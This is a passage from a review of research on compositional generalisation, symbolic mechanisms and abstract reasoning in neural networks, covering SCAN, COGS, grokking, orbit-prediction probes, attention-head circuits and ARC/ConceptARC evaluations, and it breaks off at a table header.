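The kind of variety in the data may matter more than the amount. Researchers found that transformers trained from scratch handle known words in new roles much better than known phrases in new roles. In COGS, for example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) gives the original COGS scores for transformers as 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the new combinations.

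In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) suspected that the datasets caused this difference. COGS contains hundreds of nouns but only a few ways of building a noun phrase. Seeing hundreds of nouns in the same roles provides good evidence that nouns are interchangeable, but little evidence that phrases are. Moisio and colleagues added adjectives, plurals and other constructions to COGS and made more than a hundred versions of SCAN. Variety improved generalisation about as much for structures as for words. They therefore reject the view that transformers are inherently bad at recombining structures. They also consider Geiger and colleagues' definition of a fair test too strict.

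Pretraining can provide the same variety. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained language models easily handled phrases like "the pizza in the oven" as subjects. The structure had appeared many times in the models' training data, although the test sentences had not.

### New behaviour and new structure in programs

Developers rarely publish the training data of large models, so it is hard to tell how far a test lies from those data. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by listing all of the roughly 7 million programs in a tiny language. Each program is a formula in one variable with at most six operations, such as adding, dividing or taking a sine. A transformer receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown formula and has to write a formula that produces them. The researchers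 trained their transformers from scratch on a million formulas.

They measured novelty by behaviour (the shape of a formula's graph) and by structure (how its operations fit together). For each measure, they trained a network on formulas from the central 80% of the range and tested it on other central formulas and on the outer 20%.

| What was new in the outer formulas | Solved at the first attempt, central formulas | Solved at the first attempt, outer formulas |
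|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

New behaviour did not affect the success rate, but new structure cut it by about 30%. Larger networks did better on both kinds of test, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying computing power by the same factor. The gap between familiar and new structures widened as the networks grew.

When the test formulas came from a different mix than the training formulas, the ones the networks solved were closer on average to a training formula than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues interpret this as local approximation, in which a network fills in between remembered examples rather than building a solution from basic principles. This resembles Jeff Mitchell's idea of local fit. But in the test of new behaviour, the networks combined familiar operations into functions unlike any in training just as well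 as into familiar ones, which is evidence against this interpretation. Distance is also an imperfect explanation for failure, since formulas far from the training set may simply be harder to find.

Variety in the training formulas helped here as well. Networks trained on formulas chosen only for varied behaviour solved 30.5% of similar test formulas but about 10% of the others. Networks trained on formulas that varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% of each kind. The experiment did not let the networks write out intermediate reasoning, as many current coding systems do, and its longest programs had only six operations. Its results are precise for small transformers that answer directly, but they are only weak evidence about large coding models.

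### Relating a new task to a known one

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, tried to extend the reach of networks by changing what they learn. *Learning to Extrapolate* had rewritten a new input as a training point plus a difference. Ousherovitch and Wang do the same with whole tasks. To predict the path of a projectile under a gravity of 25, for example, their method starts from a known path at 20 and applies a change of +5 learned from other pairs of tasks. In general, it predicts

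$$\hat y = \Psi(x, f, \phi)$$

where $x$ is the input, $f$ is a known task, $\phi$ is the change that leads from it to the new task, and $\Psi$ is a network trained on pairs of known tasks. Given a few examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of the new task, the method looks for the known task and the change that fit them best:

$$(f^*, \phi^*) = \arg\min_{f,\,\phi} \sum_i L\bigl(y_i, \Psi(x_i, f, \phi)\bigr)$$

Ousherovitch and Wang also used the method with pretrained language models, which they trained further on related tasks. One test used pairs of text operations, such as interlacing a word with its reverse and then removing the vowels. The models had learned the single operations but had not been trained on these combinations.

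| Method | Correct on 200 new combinations |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 19.8% |
| Written reasoning, majority of 16 answers | 30.2% |
| Relational method | 45.3% |
| Relational method, told the right operations | 76.0% |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in identifying the parts. The other errors occur even when the model knows which operations to combine. On a parity task, models trained on groups of two to five bits got 66.07% right on groups of six, compared with 52.86% for ordinary training, which is close to guessing.

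As in *Learning to Extrapolate*, the starting point and the change must each have occurred in training. For tasks built from separate parts, the researchers also had to decide which relations there were and label how the training tasks were related. The network learned from data how to apply those relations. Ousherovitch and Wang offer ways to relax this requirement but describe finding the relations from scratch as an open problem.

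### From artificial languages to natural ones

Invented languages let researchers control exactly what a network has seen, but they also remove most of the clues that ordinary language provides. In SCAN, the network sees "jump" only as a one-word command, whereas an English verb usually appears in many kinds of sentences.

Lake and Baroni's first paper included a small test with real languages. They trained a recurrent network on 10,000 short English sentences with French translations, plus 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste". The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions, replaced "daxy". So in translation too, a network can fail on a word it has seen in only one context, but ordinary words usually soon appear in others.

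Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether a transformer that does better on SCAN also translates better. With plenty of training data, their modified transformer was no better than the ordinary one at translating German into English. With little data, for Nepali and Sinhala, it improved a standard measure of translation quality by 3.6% to 13.1%. They also built a French version of the "jump" test. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, as in "nouvelle réponse" (new response) and "réponse spécifique" (specific response). In the training set of about 1.5 million sentence pairs, "response" was paired only with "specific", and the models were then tested on "new response". The modified transformer did 14% better than the ordinary one on this test. The skill that SCAN measures seems to help most when data are scarce or the test differs systematically from the training set.

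Perfect consistency would also be the wrong goal for much of natural language. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, note that many words change their meaning with context, as in idioms, while words such as "all" and "some" hardly change. They therefore tested networks on sentences that combined these stable words with invented nouns and verbs. A reader can tell that "All Jabberwocks flug" contradicts "some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what a Jabberwock is. Some of the networks scored very well on ordinary test sentences but did not treat words like "all" and "some" consistently when the nouns and verbs were new, even though the training data contained those stable words in a wide variety of sentences.

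## What structure is found inside trained networks

Goodwin and colleagues' results suggest that a network can score highly on a test without having learned a general rule. It may instead rely on a collection of separate associations that produce the same answers.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, deliberately produced both kinds of network. They trained transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns from Marcus's infant study, using five million sequences of arbitrary tokens. In one training set, every token could stand for either A or B. In another, half the tokens always stood for A and the other half for B, so a network could identify the pattern by remembering which half each token belonged to. Networks trained on either set scored nearly perfectly on ordinary test cases.

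Li and Webb then replaced the part of the internal activity typical of ABA with the part typical of ABB, or the reverse, at the token that distinguishes the two patterns. This switched the answer to the one the other pattern requires in 98% of cases in networks trained on the first set, but almost never in networks trained on the second.

A better test can also expose the difference. When Li and Webb used a vocabulary of only 100 tokens and swapped the tokens' roles in the test, the networks trained on fixed roles failed. But researchers have to guess the shortcut before they can design such a test. Inspecting the network gives separate evidence, although they still have to guess what to look for.

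### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood case of a learned rule is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 gives 7. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers trained on such tasks first memorised their examples and then, much later, suddenly began to get new cases right. The researchers called this grokking.

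In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer from random weights, using one-hot encoded numbers, on about 3,800 sums, or 30% of the 12,769 entries in the full addition table. The network memorised the training sums within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on the rest of the table stayed low until around pass 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

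The network adds by rotating. On a clock with five hours, each hour is worth 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Together they make 504°, a full turn plus 144°, which is the position of 2. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with identities familiar from school:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
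$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the combined angle.

| Possible answer to 3 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 144° | 72° | 0° | 72° | 144° |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 hours, a single rotation gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five rotations of different speeds. An answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at one speed but −0.990 at another.

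Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five rotations from the network's output worsened its performance, while removing everything else improved it slightly. So the network relied on the rotations. Networks with other random starting weights learned rotations with different speeds but used the same method.

The network learned the circle from the task's data, without anyone building it in. The circle is global structure in Jeff Mitchell's sense, because the angle that represents 3 has to work in every sum that contains a 3.

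Whether and when the network generalised depended on how much of the table it was trained on. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalised after 40,000 passes. With 30% to 50% it generalised late, and with 60% or more it did so at once. The table is small, and the share can be far smaller on other tasks. Nanda and colleagues also observed grokking on ordinary five-digit addition with only 700 training examples, out of 10 billion possible pairs.

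Something also had to push the network away from the memorised answers, and Freeborn expected that nothing would once the loss was low. Weight decay does, because the rotations fit the data with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never generalised. The rotation mechanism had formed well before the test score rose, but the memorised answers were still interfering with it, so for thousands of passes the test score did not show that the network was learning a rule.

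*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. This account led to the correct prediction that a network could also go back from generalising to memorising. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that researchers have also found grokking in deep networks other than transformers.

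However, grokking does not show extrapolation in Marcus's sense. The test pairs were new, but each number had appeared in about 34 training sums as the first number and about 34 as the second, so all the test pairs lay inside the training space. If the researchers had left the number 50 out of training, nothing in training would have given it the correct angle.

### Orbits without gravity

Jeff Mitchell and colleagues' main example of global structure was Newton's law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer would arrive at this law by learning to predict orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions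 accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

After further training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the others poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula matching the network's answers. They applied it to five samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The program found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

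Part of this test may have been unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the recorded positions contain little information about one of the three quantities in the law. But three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which the positions do reveal.

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They also used it on a simpler task, in which a walker on a line of five positions starts at position 1 and moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays put. The sequences "R" and "R L R" both end at position 2. The probe works as follows:

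1. Invent a small task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on a few sequences with these labels.
3. Record the labels it gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat this with many random labellings.

If the network extrapolates from the walker's position, it should give "R" and "R L R" the same label in every one of these tasks. For sequences that end in different places, its labels should often differ. In symbols, the first part of the probe measures

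$$\Pr\bigl[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\;\big|\;\phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr]$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the network after training on the small dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the true position after the sequence $x$.

On the walking task, 100% of every network's top predictions were legal moves. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A recurrent network scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92.

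The results were worse for the board game Othello. After pretraining on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. But on the probe it scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than the same design starting from random weights, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had learned enough about the board to choose the next move but not enough for other tasks.

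For the orbits, the small tasks used simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different solar systems and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it relied on rules that each worked for one kind of task, a patchwork like the one Freeborn describes. However, the probe measures what carries over to new tasks, not what the network used to predict the orbits so well.

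### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the failure to three features of the original design and changed each of them.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its internal map was so distorted that a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. In smaller experiments on sine waves, the map's quality followed a formula in which doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

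This also caused small errors to build up when the network predicted several steps ahead, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network much more robust.

These two changes improved the predictions, but the network still did not compute forces accurately. It fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done. Liu and colleagues then reduced the number of past positions the network could use from 100 to 2. Two are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step $\Delta t$ the next position is approximately

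$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{\lVert \mathbf r_t\rVert^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the sun's pull, where $M$ is the sun's mass.

The researchers used linear probes to find out what each network had learned. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The table shows how closely the best probes' estimates matched the true values, where 1 is a perfect match.

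| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because an error in one position matters less when the network has many others. A developer choosing between the two networks by test score would therefore choose the one that fits ellipses.

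A standard transformer can learn global structure from orbits, since an ellipse links distant parts of a planet's path. But it can predict well without learning the more general force law, and the long context it is usually given favours learning the ellipse. Liu and colleagues suggest that only a network that computes forces could handle situations radically unlike its training, though their experiments do not test this.

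People who already knew Newton's law made the change that led to Newton's forces. They chose two positions because Newton's equation requires two. They also used the same sun for every orbit, so the network could treat the strength of the pull as fixed. If the suns had unknown and varying masses, two positions would not be enough to determine that strength. Others have given stronger hints. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 system by Lemos and colleagues that recovered the law of gravity with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

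Linear probes show that a network's activity contains a quantity, but not that the network uses it, and researchers have to know which quantity to look for. The removal experiments on modular addition are stronger evidence of use because they changed the network's answers.

### Circuits that copy and compare symbols

Marcus's central claim is that networks lack operations over variables. Attention heads, the parallel units of a transformer's attention layer, provide more direct evidence about this claim than the clock arithmetic and orbit examples, which do not test it. Each head has its own weights for selecting earlier positions and passing on information from them.

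In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described a simple copying circuit called the induction head. If a text contains "blicket dax" and later "blicket" again, the head finds the earlier "blicket" and retrieves what followed it, "dax". Zhou and colleagues used a short program with the same method to explain how transformers copy unrepeated symbols. Small transformers can learn this circuit from the task's own data. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to continue repeated sequences. Its performance improved sharply when induction heads formed, and in another run it grokked the task from 512 examples.

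An induction head cannot complete an ABA pattern with new syllables, because no earlier example contains the right answer. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit that can. They gave Llama3-70B, a pretrained language model with public weights, two complete examples of a pattern made of random English tokens, followed by an incomplete third. It got 95% right. In syllables, the task looks like this:

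| Example 1 | Example 2 | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ga ti ga | li na li | wo fe | wo |

Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work in sequence. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare each example's third item with the two before it. In "ga ti ga" they link it to the first item and pass on that item's position but little about its identity, which marks the third item as an A. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers then use the two examples to predict that the next item is also an A. Finally, retrieval heads find "wo", the token that fills the role of A in the current example.

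The researchers tested this by copying internal activity from one prompt to another. In "ga ti ga" the last syllable plays the role of A, while in "ti ga ga" the same syllable plays the role of B. Copying the activity of the relevant heads moved the model's prediction towards the other pattern's answer, although the syllable at that position was the same. When the researchers switched off the most important heads, the probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left.

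Llama3-70B needed just two examples, but only after pretraining on a vast amount of text. Li and Webb's networks, which had no pretraining, needed far more examples. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, networks trained on 200 different sequences did not generalise. In networks trained on 100,000 or more, changing the internal activity that represented the rule always switched the answer. These transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but applied the rule to new tokens differently.

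Variety mattered as much as quantity. Networks trained with 100 tokens and two patterns solved the task, but changing the activity that represented the rule switched only 5% of their answers, compared with 95% for networks trained with ten patterns. Some networks with small vocabularies also developed the symbolic mechanism if training continued long after they had solved the task, much as in grokking.

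Li and Webb then tested a network of fully connected layers without attention. In all five runs, changing the rule activity switched every answer. They conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. This seems to contradict Marcus's result with fully connected networks, but his networks gave each position its own input weights. In Li and Webb's network, a token has the same learned vector at every position, and the output layer uses these vectors too, so what the network learns about a token in one place carries over to the others. This weight sharing removes part of the training independence that Marcus blamed for the failure.

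### Roles, fillers and what they leave open

A circuit for one pattern could be an isolated case. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for symbolic structure more widely with a method called DISCOVER. It treats a list or sentence as a set of fillers, each with a role. In the list Q M Z, for example, Z is a filler and "third" is its role. If $f_i$ and $r_i$ are lists of numbers for the fillers and roles, the method tries to reproduce a network's internal representation with the formula

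$$E = W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Bigr)+b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ convert the sum into the form the network uses. If the formula is right, replacing Z with U only requires subtracting the term for "Z in third place" and adding the term for "U in third place".

McCoy and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on 50,000 examples each of copying, reversing or interleaving lists of up to six letters. They then replaced each network's representation of its input with the output of the formula. With a suitable choice of roles, the networks still gave the right answer at least 97% of the time on average, whether they were fully connected, recurrent or transformers. A version of the formula that ignored the order of the letters did badly.

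The method also worked on pretrained language models. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the researchers edited single fillers or roles in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar tasks. For example, they changed the model's internal representation of the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time.

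These results weaken Marcus's claim that back-propagation finds correlations between features but never between variables. The retrieval heads in Llama3-70B look up whatever currently fills a role, which is close to what he meant by an operation over a variable, and nobody designed them into the model. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that such mechanisms must be innate. They also see it as support for the older view, which Marcus shares, that abstract reasoning requires some kind of symbol processing.

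But the learned versions are only approximate. Yang and colleagues found that the heads' output still contains some information about the particular tokens, so the content of a problem may affect the reasoning. The tests also used tokens from the models' vocabularies, so they do not show how the models would handle a symbol that never occurred in training, like "blicket" in Marcus's network.

DISCOVER also requires researchers to propose the roles in advance, and a successful formula may contain distinctions that the network does not make. The method describes how a network represents a list or sentence, but not how the network builds or uses that representation.

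It also doesn't show that a network can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues left some pairs of fillers and roles out of the data used to fit the formula, and in most cases the formula still predicted them well. But the networks had been trained on those pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop this orderly structure only for combinations in their training data, which would explain why they often fail on others. In word2vec, for example, the vector for "queen" fits the arithmetic of "king", "man" and "woman", but training would not have put that vector in the right place if the text had never included "queen".

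## Melanie Mitchell's critique and puzzles with a few examples

Llama3-70B could complete a new pattern after two examples, but only because of its pretraining. Melanie Mitchell told Communications of the ACM in 2023 that "the essence of abstraction and analogy is few-shot learning," or learning from a handful of examples. She said it makes no sense to train a system on tens of thousands of examples if the goal is humanlike abstraction.

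### Concepts and shortcuts

In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) reviewed symbolic programs, deep learning and systems that search for probabilistic programs, and concluded that no AI system was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions. One of her examples is the concept of a bridge. Anyone who knows bridges over rivers also understands a bridge between two people. Networks can name what is in a photograph, but in her view they lack this rich understanding of the categories they name. In *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, she calls forming humanlike abstractions the field's most important open problem.

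Mitchell also doubts that high scores prove much. By 2023, deep learning systems had beaten the average person on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people find the missing piece of a geometric pattern. She found that the systems had needed a large set of training puzzles and had relied on shortcuts, accidental regularities in the test material that lead to right answers.

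In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 talk, Mitchell compares such systems to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse was reading facial expressions to know when to stop. Mitchell wants AI researchers to run similar control experiments instead of reporting only accuracy.

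In 2023, though, Mitchell was surprised that GPT-3 could solve some letter puzzles, and she rejected the description of such models as mere "stochastic parrots". Like Marcus, she expected that networks would have to work with something like symbols, and said nobody knew how to build in that ability. Training may produce it without anyone designing it, as the retrieval heads in Llama3-70B suggest.

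Adults bring years of experience to any new task, including Marcus's copying puzzle, and Mitchell notes that researchers disagree about how much of their basic knowledge of objects is innate. A workable version of her standard would allow earlier experience, but not thousands of puzzles of the same kind.

### A puzzle with two examples

The best-known test of this ability is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet created at Google in 2019. It has 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet published 800. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply this rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle but use a shared set of basic concepts, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

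Language models usually receive the grids as digits that stand for colours. In this small puzzle, 0 is black, 3 is green and 5 is grey:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&5&0&0\\5&0&0&5\\0&0&0&5\\0&5&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}5&5&0&0\\5&0&0&3\\0&0&0&3\\0&3&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&5&0&5\\0&5&0&5\\0&0&0&5\\5&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&3&0&5\\0&3&0&5\\0&0&0&5\\3&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

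$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0&5&5\\0&0&0&5\\5&5&0&0\\0&0&0&5\end{pmatrix}\to\ ?$$

The rule is that groups of fewer than three connected grey cells turn green. In the last grid, the three grey cells at the top right stay grey, and all the others turn green:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0&5&5\\0&0&0&5\\3&3&0&0\\0&0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

But "keep the largest group and turn the rest green" also fits both examples, and it gives the same answer here. The two rules give different answers only on other grids, such as one with a group of three and a group of four. A solver can therefore get this puzzle right without finding the intended rule.

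The rule about small groups comes from one of the ARC puzzles that Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave to 260 people in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*. Each person had up to 75 puzzles and three attempts at each. Average accuracy was about 90% among 40 people whom the researchers supervised by video and about 80% among 220 online participants, after the researchers had excluded those who solved ten puzzles or fewer. People got faster during the session, but their accuracy fell slightly, so they must have had most of their ability to find rules before they started.

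Melanie Mitchell said in 2023 that the best program in the latest ARC competition had solved only 20% of the puzzles, mostly by brute-force search. People often told her that GPT-type models would soon solve them, but she was "pretty convinced that they will not". By late 2024, a prerelease version of OpenAI's o3, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 88% at its high-effort setting. She puts the estimated cost at close to $5,000 per puzzle. Her forecast was wrong about the scores, but how o3 had reached them was still an open question.

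### Grading the rule as well as the answer

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Melanie Mitchell, 2023) makes this easier to study with a simpler set of puzzles, ten for each of sixteen concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 test cases. A solver that has grasped "inside" should recognise it in all ten of the concept's puzzles. In 2023, people did much better than GPT-4 and the two best programs from an earlier ARC competition.

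Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, returned to these puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026). They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all of which reason before answering. Each model had one attempt at each test case and had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. Some runs showed the grids as digits and others as pictures. In some runs, the models could also write and run Python programs.

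| Model, medium effort | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% right at the first attempt. By accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better than people when it received the puzzles as text. Some of Claude's errors were only in formatting, and its accuracy rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if grids with stray brackets or commas count as right.

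The researchers then classified the stated rules by hand as correct and intended, correct but unintended, or incorrect. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude's rule amounted to this. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This fits all the examples but depends on the arbitrary choice of digits for the colours, so the researchers graded it as correct but unintended. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which is incorrect because it does not fit the examples.

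The next table covers only the test cases with a right answer. The models worked from text and could use Python.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

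More than a quarter of o3's right answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's. However, nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to grade. Among the rest, people gave the intended rule 91% of the time.

This also affects how far behind people o3 was. The model gave both the right grid and the intended rule in 55% of all test cases. People did so in between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear rules were the intended ones. The gap may be small, although the models do seem to take shortcuts more often than people do.

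In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude's shortcut was to identify the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of the box around it. This rule works for the examples and all three of the puzzle's test grids, but it has nothing to do with one shape lying on top of another. The models' rules used words such as "cell", "row" and "value" more often than people's rules did, and words such as "object" and "square" less often. This resembles Jeff Mitchell's contrast between local fit and global structure, since a rule about the digits in one set of examples may not hold in a new setting.

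### What the image results show

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Because infants under about nine months do not search for hidden objects, Jean Piaget concluded that they do not know the objects still exist. Later researchers suggested that infants may know this but be unable to coordinate the search. Poor performance can hide competence, and Beger and colleagues found signs of this in the image version of the puzzles.

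When given images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The table compares the two for every test case, with Python available. The rule figures include cases where a model found the intended rule but produced a wrong grid.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
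| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Accuracy understates the models' grasp of the rules in images, and misreading the grids is a likely cause. Errors that seemed to come from faulty vision, such as getting the grid's size wrong, affected 49% of o3's gradable answers and 77% of Gemini's. But all three models found fewer intended rules in images than in text, so their trouble with vision also affected their search for the rule.

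When the puzzles were given as text, o3's accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than the rate at which it found the intended rule, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. Claude's two figures were nearly equal because it often stated the intended rule but then produced the wrong grid.

A model's stated rule may differ from the process that produced its answer. The researchers found that the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases in every condition they checked, so the rules are useful evidence, but they do not show how the model computed its answer. Grading the rules also required judgement. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. When the models repeated 48 test cases three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

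Another weakness of the comparison with people is that people saw colours while the models saw digits, so people could not have used Gemini's trick of sorting colours by number. Nobody has tested whether people would use it if they saw digits too. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the inference from a high score on text puzzles to humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whether or not people would use the trick.

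They also ran a small test of whether newer models depend on the digits. They gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC puzzles both with the original digits and with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2. The table shows the average of two runs.

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2, its harder successor | 23.0% | 15.1% |

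Since the choice of symbols doesn't affect the rules, the researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles has made the model depend on the usual digits. The model may also do worse with punctuation because it splits rows of punctuation into tokens less regularly than rows of digits, which would make the grids harder to read. It still solved most of the original puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, so the digits explain only part of its score.

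### Letters in an altered alphabet

Researchers had already argued about changes of this kind in a simpler setting. Copycat, an early program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter, solved letter-string analogies. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", then "pqrs" should change to "pqrt", because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such problems as well as people or better, with no training for the task. Of the four kinds of analogy problem they tested, it beat people on three and came close on the fourth.

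The alphabet appears often in pretraining text, though, and similar puzzles may appear there too. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore changed the alphabet. In one version, they reordered some of the letters and told the solver the new order. For example, if the alphabet begins r, d, m, a, k and "rdm" changes to "rda", then "dma" should change to "dmk". In another version, they replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as on the original problems, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar pattern in most of their variations on two other kinds of problem, number grids and analogies between stories.

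Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new alphabets add a second task, which is working out positions in an unfamiliar order. This requires careful counting, and the language models of the time counted badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved such problems about as well as people did.

| Test | What it controls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
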